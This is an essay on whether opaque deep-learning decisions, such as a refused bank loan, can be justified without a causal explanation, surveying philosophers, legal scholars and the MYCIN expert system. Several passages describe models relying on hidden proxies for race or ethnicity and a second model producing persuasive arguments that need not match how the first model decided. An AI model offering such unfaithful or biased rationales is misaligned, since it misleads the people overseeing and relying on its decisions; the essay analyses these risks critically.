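# Justifying deep learning decisions that cannot be causally explained

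## What it means to explain a decision and what it means to justify it

Deep learning makes computer programs from examples rather than from rules that someone writes down. Engineers take a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that tunes those numbers until the formula's outputs fit a big collection of past cases. Governments and companies use these programs to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a medical treatment. The people affected sometimes want to know why, and it is often unclear what anyone could tell them. Some philosophers and lawyers think "why" is the wrong thing to ask for. They argue that nobody can say what caused the decision, and that the bank or hospital owes people a justification, meaning reasons why the decision is acceptable.

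Suppose Ruth applies to a bank for a loan. The bank feeds her application to a neural network, which returns a score below the bank's cut-off, and the bank turns her down. Ruth asks for an explanation. She is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions.

### What the network computes

Ruth's application enters the network as a list of numbers, such as her income, her debts and how long she has had her job, which pass through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum to the next layer, usually after turning negative sums into zero. The last node produces the score. In *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, Kasirzadeh (2019) counts a network as deep if it has many layers between input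 and output. Training sets the weights by looking for a function *f(x)* that approximates an unknown function *g(x)*, which gives the right answer for every applicant *x*. It does this by making the total error over past cases as small as possible. For a loan, these might be records of who repaid.

A toy version shows how the problem arises. It has three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 10: income (Ruth has 4), debts (6) and time in her job (1). Node A computes income minus debts, and node B computes income plus time in job, minus 6. Either node outputs zero if its result is negative. The score is A + B, and the bank lends if the score is at least 1. Ruth's A is 4 − 6 = −2 and her B is 4 + 1 − 6 = −1, so both become zero. Her score is therefore 0, and the bank refuses the loan.

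Ruth would get the loan if her debts fell to 3, if her income rose to 6, or if her time in the job rose to 3. One more point of income alone would not help her, and neither would one more point of time in the job, but the two together would be enough. In a plain weighted sum, a point of income would add the same amount to everybody's score. Here it adds nothing to Ruth's score and two points to the score of somebody with a high income and few debts. So even for this tiny network, the question of what mattered has several correct answers, and the effect of an input depends on the other inputs. A reader can keep track of this with two nodes, but fifty inputs have more than a thousand trillion combinations that might matter jointly, and a real network can have many millions of weights.

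The bank could store every multiplication that went into Ruth's score and repeat them all tomorrow. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls such a system a "mathematical glass box" for this reason, and distinguishes models by how well people can understand them. A person can take in a simple linear regression all at once. A long list of rules is too much for that, but an expert can still inspect it piece by piece. In Zerilli's view, a deep network allows neither, because its relationships are not linear and its inputs interact in too many ways to disentangle. Zerilli borrows a phrase from the psychologist David Marr for such processes, whose interaction is "its own simplest description". The complete record of Ruth's refusal therefore cannot be reduced to a shorter one.

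People also call a system a black box when its workings are secret or when they lack the training to understand it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that some systems are opaque simply because their developers claim them as a trade secret. A bank might score applicants with six short rules and refuse to disclose them, and a court order would fix that. Ruth may not know what a regression is, but a patient statistician could help her. Neither remedy addresses the complexity of a deep network, which even a statistician with full access and unlimited time could not understand. The argument for justification starts from this complexity.

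In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) describe the same gap using an algorithm that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. Its designers know that it searches a huge database for patterns, but not which pattern led it to recommend a given sentence. Brożek and colleagues think the phrase "black box" combines four separate complaints (opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and missing justification), and they regard only strangeness and unpredictability as genuine problems.

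### Causes and reasons

A factor is a cause of a decision, such as the refusal, if changing that factor and leaving the rest as it was would have changed the outcome. The same test works for a group of factors. A *causal explanation* identifies which inputs or internal steps made the difference in this sense. Philosophers call theories of this type manipulability accounts of causation. Ruth's case needs only the test, although defenders of these accounts have typically wanted something more ambitious, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. They have sought a definition of causation that does not itself presuppose causation.

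Inputs are easier to test than internal steps, though. The bank can change the income in a copy of Ruth's application, run the network again and see within seconds whether the score changes. To test the internal steps, somebody would first have to work out which nodes, or groups of nodes, carry out which part of the computation, and then intervene on those. When people say that the causal path is lost, they mean the whole route from the inputs through the internal steps to the score, which a few edited applications don't reveal.

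Ruth could also mean other things by "why". Kasirzadeh lists five questions about a rejected job applicant, and they apply to Ruth's loan too. Which inputs caused the refusal? Which ones merely correlate with refusals? What did the engineers set the training procedure to optimise? How did this particular set of past cases affect the decision? Which measurable facts did the bank choose to represent Ruth? Most work on explaining AI looks for causes and correlations, which Kasirzadeh thinks are only part of the answer. If staff turnover is costly, an employer may define a good employee as one who stays a long time. That definition then affects every rejection, but it doesn't appear in the applicant's data.

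Even if Ruth got all five answers, she might not know whether the bank had treated her acceptably. The legal scholar Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, also uses the example of a refused loan. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification, because the rules of the market allow lenders to refuse on that ground. It is invalid to refuse because of race, gender or neighbourhood, because the applicant paid no bribe, because the loan officer staked the application at poker and lost, or because a random number generator produced an unlucky number. Hadfield then imagines scanning the loan officer's brain. The scan might accurately show that a certain region was instrumental in the refusal, but this cause is neither a good nor a bad reason for refusing anybody a loan.

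A *justification* gives reasons why a decision, or the system that makes it, is acceptable by some standard, whatever caused the decision. The standard may be a law, a professional rule or a moral principle. A decision or system is *justifiable* when someone can give adequate reasons of this kind for it.

Philosophers of action mark the difference with the terms *motivating reason* and *normative reason*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines motivating reasons, roughly, as those that the person acting takes to favour an action and that guide her. Normative reasons are roughly those that favour or justify the action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer. A normative reason can therefore count in favour of a decision even if it did not move anyone to make it.

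Babic and colleagues illustrate this with John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. He knows that going to his doctor instead would put nobody else at risk, but he can't be bothered. His motive fully explains why he donated, but it does not justify the donation. If John had been healthy, the need for blood would have been an excellent reason for him to donate, even though it would have played no part in his decision.

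The word "motivating" fits a loan officer who believes that Ruth is a bad risk better than it fits a neural network, which has weights. Babic and colleagues treat motivating reasons as causes, though they add that their argument does not depend on this. Zerilli is willing to describe networks in terms of beliefs and desires. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* objects that it is unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could ground the attitudes involved in having a reason. It is safer to speak of causes for networks and to keep motivating reasons for people. Writers on AI who mention a network's motivating reasons usually mean whatever caused its output.

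Ruth could also receive an explanation that looks causal but may not be. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward, without examining the model's computation. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, build a simpler approximation of the network and report a number for each input, such as Ruth's debts or income, that estimates how much it contributed to the output. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches how the model reached its output. A post-hoc explanation can sound plausible and still be unfaithful.

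The bank can have either a causal explanation or a justification for refusing Ruth's loan without having the other. Suppose it reruns her application with only the postcode changed, and the score clears the cut-off. The bank then has a true causal explanation, that her postcode caused the refusal, but no justification, because where an applicant lives is on Hadfield's list of invalid grounds. Suppose instead that Ruth's monthly repayments already exceed her income, so any careful lender would refuse her. The bank can justify the refusal by giving that reason, even if nobody knows how the network arrived at the score.

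The reason for refusing the applicant would still be good even if the network had again responded to her postcode. Whether the bank would then have justified its decision, or only shown that a better procedure reaches the same one, depends on the standard. The refusal would be acceptable under a standard based only on outcomes. Hadfield would not accept it, because she thinks the applicant needs to know that the decision was not based on illegitimate factors. She writes that people can do without the causal details, except where a rule about how to decide makes causes relevant.

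### MYCIN, which could print its rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It was an expert system, meaning that its knowledge consisted of if-then rules written by people. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, describes how explanation began as a debugging aid, a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team saw that an English version would also be useful to doctors. By the time they published a journal article in 1975, explanation had become one of the project's main topics, and users could type WHY and HOW to move up and down the chain of reasoning. In a later survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

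Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints a rule that uses the answer to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up the rule above it, about whether the patient has received steroids, and a third reaches a rule that connects steroids with particular bacteria as causes of meningitis. These are the rules the program was actually running, so they give the doctor a nearly complete account of the causal path.

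MYCIN could not give the doctor a reason to believe its rules. Clancey ran into this problem while trying to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students. One rule forbade tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could follow the rule and print it, but the program did not contain the reason for it. When doctors were asked to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't either. Clancey at this point still used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) took the more modest view that the missing justifications would have helped later readers see why somebody wrote a rule, but would not have proved it correct.

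Learned models lack the written rules that MYCIN could print. Hadfield points out that explaining an expert system's recommendation means recovering choices that the programmers made. A system for the same job today would more likely train on thousands or millions of patient records and learn its own way of matching treatments to cases. Even if Ruth's loan officer could type WHY into the bank's network, it would have no rule to print.

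### The argument in four premises

Babic and colleagues conclude from four premises that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

1. **The causal path cannot be recovered.** Nobody can trace, in a form that a person could use, how Ruth's application led to her refusal. Babic and colleagues claim this for models with very many input dimensions, such as those that work on images, genetic data or health records. They exempt simple models, for instance one that predicts diabetes from age, weight and body mass index.
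2. **Post-hoc methods do not recover it.** LIME and SHAP promise the considerations that drove the output and, according to Babic and colleagues, deliver a rationalisation.
3. **What decision subjects need is a justification.** Babic and colleagues hold that a right to a justification is what really matters to people like Ruth, and a right to an explanation is not. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, defend a weaker version, in which people need justifications as well as descriptions of how the system works.
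4. **A deployer can give a justification without knowing the path.** For Babic and colleagues the thing to justify is how the use of the system distributes expected benefits and harms. The bank can argue for that from the outcomes, from the process that led to them, or from both.

The premises can fail separately, with different results for Ruth. If someone learned to trace the path, premise 1 would be false and the bank could tell her the cause, but she might still care more about the justification. If premise 3 were false while the first two held, the bank would owe her something it could not supply. It would then have a reason to replace its loan network with an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Babic and colleagues favour such models where they work, but doubt that these models can replace the largest systems.

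Premise 4 depends on which standards a justification has to meet. Babic and colleagues discuss a patient waiting for a kidney. One commitment they say might govern the queue is that race, ethnicity and religion should never enter into the decision, whatever the consequences. A bank that accepted the same commitment for loans would have to show Ruth that her race played no part in its decision to refuse her.

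## The philosophical case for justification in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues draw mainly on medicine and law to argue that people like Ruth need a justification, and that a deployer can give one without knowing what caused the decision.

Babic and colleagues start from the premise that people who ask for an explanation expect to hear the consideration that moved the decision-maker. For a large network, they say, nobody can supply this, and post-hoc methods only appear to. These methods also give people a good normative reason only by luck, because fitting a simpler model is a technical process that does not reliably track moral considerations. A justification is meant to give only normative reasons. Finding them requires moral reasoning and facts about the applicant and the consequences but, in their view, not facts about the network's weights.

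### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust what they do not understand, in reply to the many who want explanations as a basis for trust. Paracetamol relieves pain and people have taken it for decades, although researchers still do not fully know how it works. Trust in medicines comes from clinical trials, regulators and doctors. If the public came to believe that the US Food and Drug Administration had no interest in patient safety, its approval would no longer reassure them, however well chemists understood the drug.

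People can also understand something and still distrust it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm that ranks patients for donated organs. It weighs legitimate factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less.

The sports car example also supports the case for explanation. Patients would distrust the algorithm because they could read its rule. If a deep network used the same rule, it would do the same harm, but patients might keep trusting it. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that understanding an algorithm can be enough to distrust it. Someone deciding whether to rely on a bank or a hospital needs to know the grounds for distrust at least as much as the grounds for trust.

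Paracetamol is a better model for some AI systems than for others. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, considers the related argument that patients would rather have a treatment that works than one that doctors can explain. He thinks this intuition depends on special features of medicine: trials can measure whether the treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. By contrast, the interests of Ruth's bank conflict with hers, and the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A hospital system that reads scans could go through something much closer to a drug trial.

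### The appeal judge and the kidney queue

The strongest analogy for leaving a decision's causes hidden comes from appeal courts. A US appeal judge who reviews a trial normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the stated reasons are sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too friendly to the police, but this does not matter legally, and she does not try to find out what drove the decision. Babic and colleagues add that several legal routes can lead to the same result, and that the trial judge may not know her own motives. They make the same argument about a judge deciding whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands. Her reading is as persuasive as the arguments for it, whether or not she wants to protect wetlands.

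Hadfield's example of the loan officer in the brain scanner supports the same conclusion, since the scan reveals a cause of the decision, but that cause is not a reason for it. She adds that much of the detail in computer scientists' explanations means nothing to people like Ruth, and that none of it connects the decision to the rules about what a lender may do.

The appeal court analogy has a gap, however. A trial judge writes her own reasons, and knowing that she will have to defend her decision may keep her from making one she cannot defend. If a network scores Ruth on Monday and a bank employee writes the reasons on Friday, the reasons come too late to influence the decision. The bank could close much of this gap by refusing a loan only after an employee has found adequate reasons. The network's score would still be unexplained, but the reasons would affect whether Ruth got her loan.

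Babic and colleagues apply their view to Tom, who needs a kidney and whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue. A list of feature weights would not help him. A justification would compare him with the other patients on need, chance of a successful transplant and years of good health gained.

To show what an unjustifiable result looks like, Babic and colleagues suppose that the queue contains 100 people. Fifty are Black, in their twenties, and healthy apart from their kidneys. The other fifty are White, in their fifties, and in poor health. The algorithm puts the White patients in places 1 to 50 and Tom, who is Black, in place 57. This is hard to justify, but they say that someone who cares only about neutral procedure might accept it if the places came from a random draw. They think a lottery could be right for scarce vaccines in an emergency and wrong for organs in ordinary times.

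The lottery defence depends on the causal claim that a random draw produced the queue. People can test that claim without inspecting the algorithm. A fair draw would put all fifty White patients first about once in 10^29 attempts, so Tom could be confident that no fair draw had taken place. Unlike a justification that appeals only to outcomes, one that appeals to the process needs such a causal claim, at least in outline.

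### A second model that argues for the first

Babic and colleagues want people to write the justifications. A more ambitious proposal is to have a second model write them. The first model, which is opaque, makes a recommendation. The second, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, produces an argument that the recommendation is correct. This argument need not match how the first model reached its output. A person reads the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation.

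Defenders of this design give the example of Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would ulcerate his mouth and take away his appetite. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy eating. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy because most patients accept these side effects. The first model recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which is correlated with several things that do matter. Susan might reject this good advice if she learned only that ethnicity had influenced the output. The second model could instead point out what food means to Dave, which she had overlooked.

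Unlike readers of this story, Susan does not know that the recommendation is right. A second model could write an equally fluent argument for a bad recommendation, so she has to be able to tell good arguments from bad ones. The design's defenders expect bad recommendations to be detectable, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a false claim, a faulty step or an omission. But omissions are hard to spot, and Susan missed a fact that was in her own notes.

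The same defenders respond to an objection about accuracy. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time but gives no arguments, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for every answer. When they disagree, it seems that everyone should accept A's answer. The defenders reply that this depends on B's argument. The argument might include a fact which shows that A is wrong in this case, and then A's overall accuracy would count for little.

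It is possible to calculate how good B's argument has to be. Suppose both systems answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent.

- A is right and B is wrong on 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of the questions, which is 198.
- A is wrong and B is right on 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8% of them, which is 8.

A and B disagree 206 times, and A is right in 198 of those cases, or about 96%. Before anyone reads B's argument, the odds therefore favour A by about 25 to 1. To make the odds even, that argument must be of a kind that is about 25 times as likely to appear when B is right as when B is wrong. More independence between the two systems would change the odds only slightly. Even if they never erred on the same question, which is the best case for B, the odds would still favour A by 20 to 1.

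The defenders are right that an argument can outweigh a better track record, but the reader must be able to check its facts and must rarely make mistakes. If A recommends a drug and B's argument is that the patient's record lists a severe allergy to it, Susan can settle the matter by looking at the record. An argument is far weaker when it rests on weighing one reasonable consideration against another. Suppose Susan accepts all of B's good arguments and catches 90% of its bad ones. Over the 206 disagreements, she would accept 8 good arguments and about 20 bad ones, so she would do better to ignore B. To break even, she would have to catch about 96% of the bad ones.

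Babic and colleagues oppose automated justifications for a different reason. They hold that no collection of facts determines which ethical principle to adopt, and that a machine trained on public opinion can at best learn what the majority believes. They point out that slavery was wrong no matter how many people supported it. They call this scepticism a first pass and limit it to present-day machines.

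Both sides leave the final judgement to a person, so the dispute is mostly about who chooses the standard. If the bank's managers have already decided which grounds justify a refusal, people still make the moral choice when a machine searches Ruth's file for those grounds. But a machine that may pick a new ground for every applicant makes part of that choice itself.

### When the standard concerns the cause

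Some rules restrict what may cause a decision. A ban on racial discrimination forbids the bank to refuse Ruth because of her race, but allows it to refuse someone of the same race because they cannot repay. A ban on bribery forbids a judge to decide for money, even if she decides correctly. Under such rules, good reasons for a decision cannot show that it was acceptable, because it may still have had a forbidden cause.

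Hadfield concedes that a decision's causes sometimes matter to its justification, as do Babic and colleagues. Hadfield makes an exception for rules that concern causes, and most of the invalid grounds on her list are objectionable when they cause the refusal. Her account of a good doctor also concerns how the doctor decided, which was by considering the available facts carefully and without discounting anybody's pain because of race. In a footnote to their appeal court example, Babic and colleagues write that evidence of the trial judge taking a bribe would be relevant, but they regard such cases as extreme exceptions.

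Forbidden influences, such as gender, are a common risk in trained models because training picks up whatever patterns reduce the error on past cases. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe a married couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband got a credit limit twenty times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, said that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. That statement did not rule out discrimination, because a model can discriminate by gender without having gender among its inputs. The gap in credit limits did not prove discrimination either. The couple needed to know whether gender had caused the gap.

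Whether race made the difference to Ruth's refusal is a much smaller question than how the network works. The bank can partly answer it without knowing the whole path from her application to her score, by changing inputs and rerunning the network or by comparing refusals across groups. Proxies make this harder. If the network never receives Ruth's race but responds to her postcode, there is no race entry to change. To justify a decision without knowing its cause, a deployer must therefore be able to rule out the causes that the standard forbids.

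Defenders of the two-model design resist even this. They hold that procedural fairness concerns the human decision-maker, so a procedure can be fair even if the model inside it is not. They imagine a bank that requires a credit score of 700 and refuses Shyam, an Indian applicant who has 680. Unknown to the banker, the model requires 710 from Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710, so every decision fits the stated rule, and the defenders see nothing unfair in the procedure. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 applied, the banker would notice that the model's refusal broke the rule and could overrule it.

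This works because the rule is simple enough for the bank to apply without a model. Banks use deep networks when no short rule predicts repayment as well. In those cases, the banker has nothing to compare a refusal with and would not notice a hidden penalty for Indian applicants.

Babic and colleagues discuss a related problem raised by the philosopher Scott Robbins, which is why people would need machine learning if they already know which considerations are acceptable. They answer that people may know the considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might decide to admit students on college grades and admission test scores alone, and use a model to find the best combination. Limiting the inputs this way also rules out many forbidden causes, though the two scores may still partly reflect an applicant's background. The strategy is less useful for scans or full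 medical records, where nobody can list the acceptable considerations.

The two-model defenders also have an argument about the standard itself. They say past injustice has left some groups poorer, so race may carry information about repayment that no other available variable captures. On their view, a lender who uses race can still be treating relevantly similar cases alike, though they accept that the result may be unfair in substance. On Hadfield's account, race is an invalid ground for refusing a loan, however much it adds to accuracy, so knowing more about the network would not resolve the disagreement.

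### Reasons found after the decision

Babic and colleagues criticise LIME and SHAP for producing rationalisations, but their own recommended justifications also come after the fact. They reply that a justification is not a claim about what caused the output, so it can be true no matter when someone thinks of it.

Their example is a flu outbreak in which a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first. Afterwards, the staff can check whether the sickest patients did get treatment. Suppose they also discover that the hospital refused Black patients four times as often as White patients. The justification, even though it is given after the decision, still holds if the White patients were sicker, but it may fail if the hospital's measure missed illness in Black patients. Which of these happened is again a causal question, but staff can answer it by examining patients, without tracing how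 a neural network works internally.

The reply addresses the charge of dishonesty, but it is less effective against the worry that a deployer can pick whichever reason suits the result. Defenders of the two-model approach describe a bank that refuses Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, because his score is below 720, but refuses similar White applicants only if their scores are below 660. A sensible lender might use either cut-off, so each refusal looks reasonable by itself, and a banker who reads one file at a time may never notice the double standard.

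A single justification proves less when the deployer has more grounds to choose from. Suppose a bank recognises five acceptable grounds for refusal, and each independently fits 40% of applicants. Then at least one ground fits 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%, of applicants. The bank could refuse almost anyone, whatever the real cause, and still truthfully cite an acceptable ground.

Babic and colleagues admit that people can make up justifications. They still value requiring them as a check on power, because a decision-maker must commit to reasons that others can challenge, much as the burden of proof makes the state say what a defendant did. They also say that a hospital that switches from treating the sickest to treating the poorest should disclose the change and give its reasons, which may themselves need justifying. If justifications serve only to placate people, they write, society may wish to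 reconsider having them. Defenders of the two-model approach respond to Sam's case by proposing regular audits to check whether the justifications are consistent with each other.

These are good answers as long as somebody compares many cases, but Sam cannot, because he sees only his own file. His justification is worth much more if the bank fixed its grounds and cut-offs before he applied, and if an auditor can confirm that the bank applied them to every applicant.

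### What the defenders of explanation want

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The teachers could not find anyone to explain the results. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics there, asked how anybody could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) builds a theory on cases like this.

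People cannot avoid some of the institutions that have power over them. Vredenburgh argues that such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can practise what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means influencing the rules, planning their lives to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. She thinks an interest like this grounds a right only if the protection is necessary and its burdens are tolerable for everyone, including the decision-makers.

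The resulting right is fairly modest. It usually does not include the motivating reasons behind a single decision. Decision-makers owe people the relevant rules, the main reasons for those rules, and general causal facts about the outcomes the rules reward, such as what helps borrowers repay their loans. These facts concern causes in the population, not a network's inner steps. Vredenburgh would also give people free access to experts who could help them use the information.

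She uses Kyle Behm's case to show why people need reasons. Several employers rejected him for low-skilled jobs after he took personality tests, and all he learned, from a friend, was that he had scored "red". Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Applicants without a lawyer in the family could have had the same evidence and not known what to do with it. If the employers had been required to justify using the test to select staff, applicants could have disputed their reasons.

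Most of this is a right to justification under another name, and Babic and colleagues could accept it. The remaining difference is that Vredenburgh requires the stated rules to be at least roughly the ones the deployer applies, because people can't plan effectively around false rules. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how knowing the true rule can help people. It assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Somebody who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the rest of the year would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and so to have claimed too much while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised this rule, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

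That system used a rule that fits in one sentence. For deep networks, Vredenburgh relies on simpler models that imitate them, an approach Babic and colleagues reject. She accepts that some systems may be too complex to summarize accurately. She would rule out such a system if it distributes serious harms or entitlements and people have no chance to learn how to comply.

Lazar believes that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not only to people like Ruth. AI gives governments and companies new power over others. In his view, such power normally has to serve good ends, follow proper procedures and belong to somebody with the authority to use it. Citizens also have to be able to tell that it meets these conditions. He imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. A constable who orders a passer-by to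 pick up litter cannot show that she was chosen. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

He uses this to argue against replacing explanations with justifications. From a justification alone, people can learn that a decision was right, but not how it was made or whether the decision-maker had the authority to make it. People may also need explanations most when a decision was wrong, and then there is no justification to give. Babic and colleagues could reply that the absence of a justification shows that somebody is to blame. But it does not show what went wrong or how to prevent it next time.

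Much of the information Lazar asks for is available without tracing a network's computations: which rules the network was meant to apply, what data it learned from, whether similar people got similar results, and who authorised its use. He also wants to know how much each feature contributed, so that citizens can see whether the system decides for the right reasons. He thinks this is technically feasible, but Babic and colleagues deny it for large models. Philosophical argument cannot settle this factual dispute. Lazar also demands less of private companies with ordinary market power than of governments, so his argument is stronger for a welfare agency than for Ruth's bank.

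Kim and Routledge base a right to explanation on consent. People who hand over their data cannot foresee everything a company will do with it, so their consent is incomplete unless they have some assurance that they can trust the company. Kim and Routledge claim that a readiness to explain decisions afterwards uniquely helps to provide this assurance. They separate explanations that help people seek redress from explanations that help them decide whether to opt out. For the wife who applied for the Apple Card, they would require the company to name the specific features it used. However, trials and regulators can also create trust, as they do for paracetamol, so a readiness to explain is not unique in this respect. A deployer can rely on this objection only if its system has gone through comparable trials and regulation.

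Other defenders of explanation are concerned with knowledge. Baum and colleagues (2022) want a system to report what played the role of its reasons, so that the person responsible can compare them with good reasons and accept or reject the output. Schmidt and colleagues (2025) argue that a true, justified belief taken from an opaque system may still fall short of knowledge because it could too easily have been false. If a network detected a disease from an irrelevant mark that happened to be on the scan, a doctor who relied on its diagnosis would be right partly by luck.

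Defenders of the two-model approach answer that even reliable systems mostly work through proxies, so learning what influenced an output rarely shows whether it is correct. Learning that Dave's ethnicity had influenced the recommendation would not have helped Susan judge it. This is a fair point about Dave, but knowing the proxy can help her see when to doubt a recommendation, whereas a justification gives her reasons it might be right. Suppose the next patient has the same ethnicity but does not care about food. The model might recommend palliative care again, this time wrongly, and knowing that ethnicity had influenced the recommendation would give Susan the warning she needed.

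### Judging outcomes, and judging people

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees with the defenders about what people want from explanations but doubts that anybody can supply it. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that its decision depended on her short loan history. She may reasonably ask why loan history matters. It might show that people use credit responsibly, or it might only be correlated with wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. She is asking for a reason, and an automated system may not have one. Taylor compares asking the system for a reason to asking a cloud to explain why it rained. The company behind the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

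Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or reduces social mobility, people have grounds to object without searching for the source of the harm. She compares this approach to the philosopher Kate Manne's view of misogyny as something women face rather than something misogynists think.

Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve fairness and autonomy. The prospects for fairness look reasonable. As Vredenburgh notes, US employment discrimination law already relies on statistical patterns because the motives behind a single decision are hard to see. If an employer hires 50% of the applicants from one group and 35% from another, the second rate is 70% of the first. This is below the regulator's 80% rule of thumb, so it counts as evidence of discrimination, and the employer has to justify its procedure.

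The prospects are worse for autonomy. The bank could tell Ruth that it refuses 30% of applicants and that 4% of its borrowers default, but she still would not know what to do next.

All sides also disagree about whether machines should meet the same standard as people. Zerilli and colleagues asked in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) whether there is a double standard. Nobody can trace the causes of a loan officer's judgement, and her own account of it may be a rationalisation, but customers generally accept the reasons she states. On this view, people who insist on inspecting a network's internal workings ask more of it than they ask of one another. Lazar replies that institutions already explain human decisions without reading anyone's mind, by showing what procedure officials followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike. A deployer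 could show the same for an algorithm. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), whom Taylor cites, go further and argue that automated systems should meet a higher standard than people.

Even if people and networks are equally opaque, there are practical reasons to hold networks to a higher standard. One is that a single system can affect far more people. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If its maker chose a different definition of fairness, decisions could change in dozens of jurisdictions, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms only her own customers. Another reason is that networks are easier to test. The bank can submit Ruth's application to the network a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and compare the scores, but a loan officer would become suspicious when she saw the second copy.

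## What a justification has to show, and to whom

If Ruth's bank cannot say what caused its refusal, its letter has to justify the refusal in another way. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, say that a justification needs a norm (a standard from outside the system) and proof that the decision meets it. Writers who prefer justification to explanation disagree about which norm to use, what counts as proof and who should be allowed to check it.

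### Reliability

The least demanding norm is that a system should usually be right. The philosopher London defends it for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London makes the familiar point that doctors use drugs nobody fully understands, and adds that medical theories about why a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong. London therefore trusts measured accuracy more than explanations. To meet this norm, a developer would test the system on a particular task and show the results to doctors and regulators, who would allow it for that task only.

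*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) connects this idea to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The paper lists four kinds of evidence that a computer simulation is such a process: engineers have checked the program and compared its results with the world, the results hold when the assumptions change slightly, similar methods have a good track record, and experts consider the approach sound. Collecting this evidence doesn't require following the computation. *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) adds that people want interpretable models for a further purpose, such as catching errors or preventing discrimination, and can often achieve it by other means, for example by checking the training data or the outcomes.

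As Lazar's point about medicine suggests, this kind of evidence is worth more to a patient than to Ruth, whose interests conflict with the bank's. A network could be reliable at predicting repayment or at predicting profit, and its mistakes could harm the bank or applicants. Its reliability does not determine which of these is acceptable. Durán and Jongsma (2021), who apply reliabilism to medical AI, similarly accept that good grounds for believing an output do not by themselves give a doctor moral grounds for acting on it.

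Evidence of reliability also covers only cases like the ones tested. A network that predicts repayment well in a boom may do badly in a recession. If the bank doesn't know which patterns the network relies on, it will struggle to predict when those patterns will stop holding.

### Robbins's dilemma

The bank could add a norm about grounds that requires the network to use only acceptable considerations. Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that this requirement leads to a dilemma. If people don't know which considerations are acceptable, learning which ones the network used will not help them judge its decision. If they do know, they face the earlier question of why they need machine learning at all.

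Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations matter without knowing how much weight to give each. This fits Ruth's loan well. The bank's managers may not know how much income makes up for a given debt, and past repayment records can help them find out.

However, the weights then need justifying too. In the toy network described earlier, an extra point of income adds nothing to Ruth's score but adds two points for someone with a high income and few debts. Income is an acceptable consideration in both cases, but Ruth could fairly object to how the network uses it.

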